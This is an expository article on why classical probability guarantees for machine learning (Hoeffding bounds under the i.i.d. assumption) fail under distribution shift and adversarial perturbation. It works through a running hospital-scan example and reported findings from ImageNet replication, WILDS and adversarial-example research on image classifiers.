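# Distribution shift, adversarial attacks and the limits of classical probability in machine learning

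## What classical probability and the i.i.d. assumption promise a learner

Machine learning fits a prediction rule, or model, to data instead of having a person write the rule by hand. A hospital that wants software to flag tumours on scans collects old scans with known diagnoses, runs an algorithm that picks the model with the fewest mistakes on them, and applies that model to new patients. Statistical learning theory uses classical probability to study why success on the old scans should carry over to the new ones. Its standard theorems give a numerical guarantee if all the scans, old and new, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Statisticians call this condition "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, where independent means that one scan gives no information about the others.

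Two things commonly break the i.i.d. assumption. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a scan with a few altered pixel values. Some researchers conclude from such failures that classical probability, as Andrei Kolmogorov formalized it in 1933, is too narrow a basis for learning. Others think the failures have a less fundamental cause.

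The guarantee rests on three layers. The bottom layer is Kolmogorov's axioms, the rules that any assignment of probabilities must obey. The next is the i.i.d. assumption, which is a claim about how data arise. The top layer is the learner's goal, which is to keep the average loss small rather than the worst loss. A critic can reject the goal and keep the assumption, or reject the assumption and keep the axioms, so a trained model's failure on changed or attacked data can be evidence against one layer without being evidence against the layer below it.

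### The axioms of 1933

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his German monograph of 1933, starts from a set of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of it, the events. For two tosses of a coin the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and "the second toss repeats the first" is the event that contains HH and TT. In plain words, the six axioms are these:

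1. Events combine. If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "both A and B" and "A without B".
2. The set of all outcomes is itself an event.
3. Every event has a probability, which is a number and never negative.
4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If A and B cannot happen together, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.
6. If each event in an endless sequence lies inside the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities fall towards zero.

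A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of events and an additive measure that assigns each event a probability. Kolmogorov's Axiom 6 matters only when there are infinitely many events. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, point out that Kolmogorov gave no substantive argument for the axiom and adopted it because it had proved expedient.

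None of Kolmogorov's six axioms mentions data, samples or the future. They constrain how the probabilities within one space fit together but don't determine which space suits which problem, which is why Kolmogorov called his system incomplete. The axioms allow sequences of trials in which each result depends on the one before, known as Markov chains, which he discusses later in his first chapter. They also allow a sequence of scans in which the thousandth follows a different distribution from the first.

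Independence enters only after the axioms, as a definition. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Kolmogorov thought the concept of independence had given probability theory "its peculiar stamp". He considered when we may regard real events as independent to be among the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences, but put it "beyond the scope of this book".

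*Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2025) uses a small example to show that independence is a property of the probability measure, not of the events alone. Let A be a roll of 1 or 2 on a die, and B a roll of 2 or 3. On a fair die, each has probability 1/3, and both happen only on a 2, with probability 1/6. The product of their probabilities is 1/9, so A and B are dependent. Now load the die so that only 2 and 3 ever come up, each half the time. A has probability 1/2, B has probability 1, and both happen with probability 1/2, which equals the product. The same two events are now independent because the probabilities of the faces have changed. Independence therefore describes the world only to the extent that the measure does.

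### When the axioms apply

Kolmogorov gave about two pages of the monograph to the link between his axioms and experience. He applied the theory to circumstances that can be repeated without limit, with a list of the outcomes regarded beforehand as possible. "Under certain conditions", which he declined to discuss, each event then has a probability with two properties. One can be practically certain that the share of a large number of repetitions in which the event occurs will differ only slightly from its probability. And if the probability is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not occur on a single repetition. Shafer and Vovk trace the first property to Richard von Mises, who founded probability on stable frequencies, and the second to a principle that Jacob Bernoulli brought into mathematical probability in a 1713 book and that later authors named after the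 French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Frequencies also motivate the axioms, because a frequency lies between 0 and 1, and the frequency with which either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their frequencies.

Kolmogorov (2004), in *The Theory of Probability*, a reprint of a chapter he wrote in the 1950s for a general survey of mathematics, shows more clearly how much a probability depends on the circumstances being repeated. He describes a factory that tests one or two hundred lamps and plots the share still burning after any given number of hours. The curve is useful only if a second sample of lamps, made from the same materials under the same conditions, would give nearly the same curve. In his other example, about half of all artillery shells land within a certain distance of the mean point of impact, but a gunner who picks out shells of especially uniform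 weight may see much less scatter. He concluded that an event has a definite probability only once one has fixed the allowable ways of setting up the series of trials. By the same reasoning, "this scan shows a tumour" may have a probability relative to a particular scanner, a particular intake of patients and the habits of the doctors who refer them, but it has none in the abstract.

In 1982 Kolmogorov went further, writing in a symposium paper that he saw "no ground to believe" that a random phenomenon must in general have a definite probability. Shiryaev quotes the paper in *On the Evolution of the von Mises' Notion of Randomness*. Kolmogorov wanted to separate randomness proper, the mere absence of a regularity that would allow exact prediction, from stochastic randomness, the subject of probability theory. Ivanenko and Labkovsky's *On regularities of mass random phenomena* (2012) starts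 from the same remark and describes the wider kind of randomness with families of probabilities instead of single ones. In the dispute over machine learning, someone who objects that next year's patients follow no fixed distribution at all is therefore challenging a common assumption among users of probability theory, but agrees with its founder that a definite probability need not exist.

Researchers also sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. For example, two patients with indistinguishable scans may have different diagnoses, and more scans of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process, such as not knowing which scanner the next hospital uses, and more information can reduce it. The axioms of probability do not distinguish between the two.

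### What the i.i.d. assumption adds

The i.i.d. assumption has two parts, identical distribution and mutual independence. Derr and Williamson add that it also implicitly assumes the data have a stable distribution at all. They treat i.i.d. as a substantial assumption that may be false of a given data set. A hospital can violate it without noticing. Ten scans of one patient are not independent, and if the radiology department replaces its scanner halfway through the collection, the early and late scans do not share a distribution. Each data set still fits inside a probability space, so neither violates the axioms of probability.

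Textbooks usually introduce the i.i.d. assumption in a line, saying that examples are "drawn independently" from a distribution. Derr and Williamson object that no text explains constructively what this drawing is. They think the closest thing to an explanation is backwards, because it has the world produce data in whatever way makes the law of large numbers true and makes the observed frequencies settle on the distribution that the theory presupposed.

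Practical advice in the same textbooks allows for data that are not i.i.d. Seldin notes that under i.i.d. sampling the order of the examples cannot matter, so one may split them in any way into a part for training and a part for checking. He still recommends shuffling them first, in case someone has sorted them alphabetically. For product reviews collected over time, he instead suggests training on the earlier ones and checking on the later ones, so that any drift becomes visible.

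### Risk and the choice to average

To compare models, a learner needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and truth. The most common choice in classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. It treats all mistakes alike, which is seldom what a user wants. In Seldin's example, a house with a fire alarm is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so keeping the average cost low requires calling the brigade whenever the chance of fire exceeds roughly 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000.

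The risk of a model h, usually written L(h), is its average loss under a stated distribution. Its empirical risk, L̂(h), is its average loss over the training data. The learner wants a small risk but can compute only the empirical risk, because the distribution is unknown. The obvious response is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk. With zero-one loss, risk is the error rate on future cases, or "true error", and empirical risk is the training error.

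Neither the probability axioms nor the i.i.d. assumption requires a learner to judge classifiers by their average loss. A scan classifier with a risk of 2% may err on 2% of patients of every kind, or it may always be wrong about a rare group that makes up 2% of patients and right about everyone else. The risk is the same in both cases. Ivanenko and Labkovsky contrast the average-loss criterion, which suits a known distribution, with a "minmax" criterion for the case where nothing is known, which ranks decisions by their largest possible loss.

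### The guarantee for a finite set of models

Suppose the hospital has n labelled scans and M candidate models chosen before anyone looked at the scans. How far can a model's training error be from its true error?

We first consider a single model h from the list. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be its losses on the n training scans, each between 0 and 1. Because training scans and future scans are identically distributed, every Zᵢ has the same expected value, the risk L(h). The empirical risk is the average of the Zᵢ, so using it to estimate L(h) is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses.

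The standard proof, which Seldin gives in full, works with exponentials. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed a large multiple of its own mean. Applied here, with E for the expected value, it gives for any positive number λ

P(L̂(h) − L(h) ≥ ε) ≤ E[exp(λ · Σ(Zᵢ − L(h)))] / exp(λnε)

The exponential of a sum is a product, with one factor for each scan. The proof then uses independence to replace the expected value of the product with the product of the expected values. If the scans depend on one another, this step is no longer justified, and the conclusion may be false. In the extreme case, the data set holds n copies of a single scan, and the training error is either 0 or 1 however large n is.

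Given independence, the rest is calculation. A lemma on bounded quantities caps each factor at exp(λ²/8), so the whole right-hand side is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and leaves exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the bound:

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to a model fixed in advance, but ERM picks the model that happened to do best on these same scans. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and take the place of a better one.

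The remedy is to make sure that no model on the list is misleading. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. This follows from the axioms alone, mainly the addition rule, and holds whether or not the events are independent. It is just as well, because 1,000 models that share the same training scans will tend to be lucky or unlucky together. The chance that any of the M models has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most 2M · exp(−2nε²). Call the chance of failure that one is willing to accept δ, set the bound equal to it, and solve for ε:

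ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, training error and true error differ by at most ε for every model on the list at once, including the one that ERM selects.

With M = 1,000 models, n = 10,000 scans and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), 2M/δ is 40,000. Its natural logarithm is about 10.6, and dividing that by 2n, or 20,000, gives 0.00053, whose square root is 0.023. So, with 95% confidence, training and true error differ by at most about 2.3 percentage points for all 1,000 models at once. For a single model fixed in advance, the margin would be 1.4 points. For a million models it would be only 3.0 points, because M enters through its logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many scans.

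The formula does not depend on what the distribution looks like, so the hospital need not know how common tumours are or how its scanner blurs an edge. The formula holds as long as some distribution exists, the training scans are drawn from it independently, and future scans come from it too. The i.i.d. assumption has been so hard to give up partly because it provides so much from so little knowledge.

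Even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, the guarantee only limits the gap between the two error rates. Both rates can still be high, because all 1,000 models may be poor. The guarantee also weakens as the list of models grows. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, n training examples, and a list that contains all 2²ⁿ possible rules. Some rule fits the training data perfectly, but at least half of the students are not in that data and the rule can only guess about them, so its expected true error is at least 25%. The formula gives a margin of more than 80 percentage points, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

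A 95% guarantee means that if many hospitals each collected 10,000 scans in the same way, at most about one in twenty would end up with a misleading set. To conclude that its own training set is sound, the hospital has to treat the unlucky case as one that will not happen. Kolmogorov allowed this step only where there is reason to think that the series in question has "no special features", and he considered a 5% chance of error "clearly insufficient" for serious scientific work. The 5% objection is easy to meet, since cutting the chance of failure to one in a thousand widens the margin only from 2.3 points to 2.7. But whatever its level, the chance of failure covers only bad luck in sampling from the one distribution, and not errors caused by a new scanner or a tampered image.

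## How distribution shift undoes the guarantee

Suppose the hospital's classifier errs on half of the scans from portable bedside scanners and on no others. Portable scans make up 1% of the training data, so the classifier's risk is 0.5%. A second hospital, which uses portable scanners for 30% of its scans, installs the same classifier and gets an error rate of 15%. The classifier still gives the same answer for any given scan, but the mix of scans has changed. The error rate has risen by 14.5 percentage points, whereas the guarantee for 1,000 models and 10,000 scans allowed a gap of about 2.3 points.

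### Where the proof breaks

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality relies on every training loss Zᵢ having the same expected value as the loss on a future scan. With two hospitals there are two risks, L_old(h) = 0.5% and L_new(h) = 15%, and the expected value of each Zᵢ is L_old(h). The later steps, including the use of independence and the union bound, still work, so training error still lies within 2.3 points of L_old(h). But the proof does not connect L_old(h) to L_new(h), and more training scans from the first hospital would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5%. The axioms of probability still hold, since each hospital has its own probability measure.

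Dependence between data points instead breaks the step that multiplies expected values. Suppose there is no second hospital, but the 10,000 scans come from 1,000 patients, with ten almost identical scans each. Each loss still has the right expected value, so the training error is an unbiased estimate of the true error for any model fixed in advance. But there are in effect only 1,000 independent losses, so the margin for 1,000 models grows from 2.3 to 7.3 points. The hospital can shrink this margin by scanning more patients, whereas more patients from the same hospital do not help with distribution shift.

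### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y has changed. In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the chance of each label given the input, does not. The running example is a covariate shift if a scan with a given appearance is equally likely to show a tumour at either hospital.

In label shift, the share of each diagnosis changes, while scans with a given diagnosis look the same as before. Suppose that 10% of training scans show a tumour, that half of the portable scans do, and that the classifier labels every portable scan healthy. The missed tumours are then 0.5% of all scans and 5% of tumour scans. At a cancer centre where 40% of scans show a tumour, the classifier still misses 5% of tumour scans, so its error rate is 2%. The chance that a portable scan shows a tumour also rises,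 from 50% to about 86%.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) itself. Doctors at the second hospital might classify a certain small growth as benign where doctors at the first called it a tumour. Suppose 3% of scans show such a growth, none of them portable, and portable scans are still 1% of the total. The error rate then rises from 0.5% to 3.5% without any change in the images.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets for measuring real shifts, instead divides the data into domains, such as hospitals, cameras or users. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every domain, but the proportions differ from those in later use, as with the portable scanners. In domain generalization, the model is applied to domains that were absent from training, such as a new make of scanner. Using a model can also cause a shift. In an example from Hornischer's *Robustness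 and trustworthiness in AI* (2026), a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and some applicants respond by altering their details to get a better outcome.

### Importance weighting

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the hospital can correct for it by multiplying the loss on each training scan by a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

A portable scan gets weight 0.30/0.01 = 30, and any other scan gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The average weighted loss then has expected value 0.01 × 30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is the risk at the new hospital. The other scans add nothing because the classifier never errs on them. A learner can also run ERM on the weighted losses to select a model for the new hospital instead of the old one.

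The correction reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 1,050. Only about 100 of the 10,000 training scans are portable, and these now carry 30% of the total weight. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 10,000 / (0.01 × 30² + 0.99 × 0.71²). The Hoeffding guarantee weakens even more, because its margin is proportional to the range of the losses. The weighted losses run from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 1, so the margin grows from 2.3 points to 69. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the losses into account, gives a margin of about 11 points for this classifier.

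The hospital also has to know the weights. In the example it only needs to count portable scans, but usually nobody knows in advance which feature matters, so the learner has to estimate the ratio of two probabilities for whole images. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) note in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* that this estimation requires individual records from the new population, which may be unavailable because of privacy rules or reporting conventions.

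Importance weighting fails where the new data lie outside the range of the old. Suppose that 30% of the new hospital's scans come from a make of scanner that the first hospital never owned. Their weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, and the training data contain no such scans to weight. The weighted average then covers only the other 70% of scans. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound on the new risk that includes a term for this lack of overlap, but the term only measures how much of the new data is missing from the old.

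Such gaps may be normal. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, observe that the set of possible inputs is usually so much larger than either sample that the same input is unlikely to appear in both. Almost any pattern of labels on the new inputs is then consistent with covariate shift.

### Bounds on the new error

Another approach is to measure how far apart the two distributions are and add that distance to the old risk. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the example that event is "the scan is portable", with probabilities of 1% and 30%, so the distance is 29 points. "The classifier errs" is also an event, and its probability cannot differ by more than the distance. If the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals,

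L_new(h) ≤ L_old(h) + total-variation distance = 0.5% + 29% = 29.5%

The true figure is 15%. The bound would be exact for a classifier that erred on every portable scan and no others, since its error rate would rise from 1% to 30%. For the classifier in the example, the importance weights give a tighter bound. No scan has become more than 30 times as common, so the error rate can have grown at most 30-fold, and it grew by exactly that much.

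In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a bound of this form with an extra term for any difference in labelling. They define the distance as twice the figure used here, which would make the bound 58.5%. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a version that uses the distance without doubling it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues criticise total variation because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences between the hospitals that no candidate model would be sensitive to.

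Their main bound therefore considers only the models in the learner's candidate set H. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

L_new(h) ≤ L_old(h) + ½D + 4√( (2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

- L_old(h) is the risk at the old hospital.
- D is a divergence. Take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree at the old hospital with how often they disagree at the new one. Half of D is the largest such difference in the samples. It requires scans from both hospitals but no diagnoses.
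- The square-root term allows for sampling error in D. Here m is the number of unlabelled scans from each hospital and d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how rich the set of models is.
- λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single model in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree at the new hospital. That rate is at most their disagreement rate at the old hospital plus half the divergence. At the old hospital, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. The new error of h is therefore at most its old error plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of the old and new errors of h*. The square-root term accounts for estimating the divergence from samples.

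Suppose some candidate model reads every scan correctly at both hospitals, so λ is zero. That model disagrees with the running classifier on 0.5% of scans at the old hospital and 15% at the new one, so half of the true divergence is at least 14.5 points and at most 29 points, the total-variation distance. With unlimited unlabelled scans, the bound would therefore lie between 15% and 29.5%. With limited scans, the square-root term makes the bound much weaker. For a modest VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, that term is about 57 points with 10,000 scans from each hospital, and still about 7 points with a million.

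λ is the more basic difficulty because calculating it requires diagnoses from the new hospital. If the two hospitals define a tumour differently, there may be no single model that does well at both. λ would then be large, but we couldn't tell from the scans alone.

### Why unlabelled data cannot rescue the learner

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm cannot get around these terms by using the new hospital's scans without their diagnoses. In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each model answers "tumour" below some cut-off and "healthy" above it. For instance, suppose the old inputs are spread evenly over this range, and those between 0.7 and 0.9 are healthy while all the others are tumours. The best cut-off for these data is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs in the top tenth of the range. If all the new inputs lie in that top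 tenth, the model gets every one of them wrong.

Importance weighting discards the old inputs below 0.9. Only tumours remain, so the cut-off moves to 1. This reduces the error rate from 100% to zero if the new patients have tumours, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are healthy. The learner has the same data in both cases, namely the labelled old inputs and the unlabelled new ones.

In the second case the labels in the top tenth have changed, which the covariate shift assumption forbids. To get round this, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues interleave the two sets of inputs in that region, placing the old ones at odd multiples of a tiny step and the new ones at even multiples. No input now occurs at both hospitals, so the assumption holds whatever the new labels are. The general argument uses two labellings that disagree on every new input. Whatever rule the learner produces, its error rates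 under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem is that for every algorithm and sample size, some labelling gives the algorithm an error rate of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

They prove this for covariate shift combined with either a small λ or a small divergence. If both are small, the earlier bound guarantees that ordinary ERM on the old data will do well, so the covariate shift assumption is unnecessary. The theorems concern the worst possible labelling, and real diagnoses are unlikely to alternate between neighbouring inputs, but excluding such cases requires an assumption about how the two hospitals are related that the available data cannot confirm. The theorems also apply only to learners that must answer on every input, and a learner that can abstain can aim for a different kind of guarantee.

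Under a suitable assumption, unlabelled data can help greatly. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new domain, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also describes problems that a learner provably cannot solve if it ignores the unlabelled data and must choose its answer from a fixed set of models.

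The same limit applies to monitoring a model after deployment. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm to go off when a shift raises the model's error rate, but not when the shift is harmless. Their method samples many alternative classifiers that fit the training data about as well as the deployed model, and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with it. The alarm goes off if this rate is unusually high on new patients compared with old ones. Their proof that the method works relies on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

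It is much easier to measure the installed classifier's error rate at the new hospital using diagnosed scans from there. With 1,000 independently sampled and diagnosed scans, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the new distribution and gives the error rate to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to distinguish 15% from 0.5%.

### Measured drops

ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the main test of image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to accuracy when researchers try to avoid a shift. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the original source, the website Flickr, from about the same period, and had online workers check them with nearly the original instructions. Every classifier they tried was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate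 on the new photographs. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" considers three causes for the drop in accuracy on its new test set. Chance in sampling 10,000 photographs explains about one percentage point. Researchers had also spent years tuning models on the original test photographs, which might have inflated the old scores. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining cause was a difference between the distributions of the old and new photographs. To test how much small differences matter, the team built three versions of the new test set, which differed in how many workers had agreed that a photograph belonged in its category. When average agreement was 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher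 than on the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 73% it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

The version with 73% agreement was meant to match the original, which scored 71%, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that it did not quite match. With only about ten workers rating each photograph, some poor photographs get high agreement by luck. Fresh ratings put agreement for the new set about 5% below the original instead of slightly above. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from noise in the selection and is weaker evidence that the classifiers were fragile. But a careful team had still produced a shift while trying to prevent one, and had not noticed it in its own measurements.

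Koh and colleagues studied shifts that arise in ordinary use. The data set closest to the running example contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Standard models scored 93.2% on new images from the hospitals in the training data and 70.3% on images from a hospital outside it, where guessing would score 50%. Earlier work suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how they stain the tissue. The table gives five of the ten results.

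| Task | What changes | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | New countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Code completion | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

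A fall in accuracy can also mean that the new cases are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues controlled for this in the satellite and wheat tasks by training a second model partly on data from the new domain and testing both models on the same new data. They did not do this for the tissue images, so some of the 22.9-point drop may have occurred because the new hospital's images are harder to classify. They also left out data sets in which shift did not hurt performance, so their results show how large a drop can be but not how often one occurs.

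Later models lose less accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet test, but their scores still drop. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) reports that CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web and is still a common baseline, scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on the re-collected version. The trend that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier models predicts a score of about 54% there. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scores only 46.1%.

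*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests newer image encoders by fitting a simple classifier on top of each with 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per category. An encoder called PE-Core-L had the best average accuracy over four shifted test sets, 82.8%, compared with 61.6% for the best earlier method based on CLIP, but it still got about one answer in six wrong. Combining PE-Core-L with a second encoder raised accuracy on the standard tests from 90.8% to 91.4% but lowered it on the shifted ones from 82.8% to 81.8%.

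Zhang and Rothenhäusler measured distribution shift in five years of daily sales of 50 products in ten shops. The differences between the shops' averages were clearly larger than sampling noise would produce if the shops shared a distribution, though they still roughly followed a bell curve. They model the shift as random and allow it to change both P(x) and P(y | x). This gives up the single shared distribution but keeps classical probability. In their model, the uncertainty in an average taken from one shop and applied to another is proportional to 1/n + δ², where n is the number of records and δ² is the strength of the shift. More records reduce only the first term. If δ² were 1/1,000, unlimited records from one shop would estimate the other shop's average no more precisely than 1,000 of that other shop's own records.

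## How adversarial perturbation undoes the guarantee

Suppose the classifier stays at the first hospital, where its risk is 0.5%, and neither the patients nor the scanners change, but an attacker can slightly alter the pixel values of each scan before the classifier reads it. Suppose also that for 60% of scans, the classifier answers correctly on the original scan but would answer wrongly after some small alteration. If the attacker finds such an alteration for every one of these scans, the error rate rises from 0.5% to 60.5%.

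### Adversarial risk

In symbols, the ordinary risk of a model h on inputs x with labels y is

L(h) = E[ loss(h(x), y) ]

Adversarial risk is the average loss after an attacker has replaced each input with the worst one within a set distance ε:

L_ε(h) = E[ max loss(h(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

The size of a change usually means the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel's value by up to 0.1. Other measures of size are the straight-line distance between the original and altered images and the number of pixels that differ. If ε is zero, the two risks are equal.

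The attacker chooses δ after seeing the model, so an attacked scan is not drawn from the training distribution. Its expected loss is L_ε(h), while the expected value of each training loss Zᵢ is L(h). Hoeffding's inequality still places the training error within 2.3 points of L(h), which is 0.5%, but not within 2.3 points of L_ε(h), which is 60.5%.

The inequality also applies to the worst-case loss, because for a given model this loss depends only on the scan and its label and lies between 0 and 1. Its average over the 10,000 training scans is therefore within 2.3 points of the adversarial risk for all 1,000 models at once, provided a technical condition holds that makes the adversarial risk well defined. Adversarial training tries to minimise this average, but the average is hard to compute. Attack algorithms search for the worst change to each scan but may not find it, and a weak search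 makes a model look safer than it is. The bound also covers only attackers who keep their changes within ε.

### The first demonstrations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) how large the gap between the two risks can be for deep neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of simple calculations. Two of their networks, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, misread only about 1.6% of new digits. They then used an optimisation algorithm to look for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. A typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%.

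Random noise did far less damage. At a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, it caused no errors in the same two networks. Even noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, reduced accuracy only to 51%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits. A test set is also a random sample, so a network can score well on it even if there is an image close to every digit that the network misclassifies.

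In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs much less computation. It calculates whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. With ε = 0.25, this single step made a type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a step of 0.1 gave an error rate of about 87%.

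Their explanation is that many models behave roughly like a weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose there are n inputs and the weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out, and their total grows only with the square root of n.

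### An optimal classifier that fails

This example simplifies one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Suppose software turns each scan into 10,000 measurements, or features. Each feature has a mean of +0.05 on a tumour scan and −0.05 on a healthy one, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the scans show a tumour. The sign of any single feature matches the diagnosis only 52% of the time. The classifier adds up all 10,000 features and labels the scan "tumour" if the sum is positive.

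On a tumour scan the sum has mean 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and standard deviation √10,000 = 100. The classifier is wrong only if the sum falls five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. No other classifier has a lower risk. The logarithm of the ratio of a scan's probability under "tumour" to its probability under "healthy" is 0.1 times the sum, so the sign of the sum always gives the more probable diagnosis.

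Suppose an attacker lowers every feature of a tumour scan by 0.1, a tenth of the noise. Each feature then has mean −0.05, and the sum has mean −500. The altered tumour scans follow exactly the same distribution as healthy scans, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. Likewise, if the attacker raises every feature of healthy scans by 0.1, the classifier labels nearly all of them as tumour scans.

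| Change to every feature | Mean of the sum on tumour scans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.00003% |
| 0.1 in a random direction | 500 | 0.00003% |
| 0.03 against the true class | 200 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 against the true class | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 against the true class | −500 | 99.99997% |

A similar contrast holds for linear regression on Gaussian data, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The loss in accuracy from making a model robust vanishes as the number of features grows if the model can fail on a fixed fraction of the possible perturbations, but not if it must withstand all of them.

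In the 10,000-feature example, the distribution is fully known and the classifier is the best possible one for it, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. The classifier minimises the average loss on unaltered scans, a measure that leaves out attacks. No other rule based on these features could do well against the attack either, because altered tumour scans are statistically identical to ordinary healthy ones. Any rule that recognises healthy scans will also call the altered tumours healthy.

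The original version of the example has one more feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. An attacker who can move it by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit comes from scans on which the strong feature indicates a tumour and the 10,000 weak ones indicate a healthy patient. Without an attack, 5% of healthy scans look like this and almost no tumour scans do, so an accurate classifier has to call them healthy. Under attack, 95% of tumour scans look like this too, and the classifier gets those wrong.

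### Concentration of measure

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a more general argument. The ordinary risk is the probability of the error region E, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker who can move an input by up to a distance b succeeds on every input within b of E, so the adversarial risk is the probability of this enlarged region. In many high-dimensional spaces, slightly enlarging a region greatly increases its probability, an effect called concentration of measure.

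Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie more than b away from a set holding at least half of the total probability. The theorem is that if the classifier's risk exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

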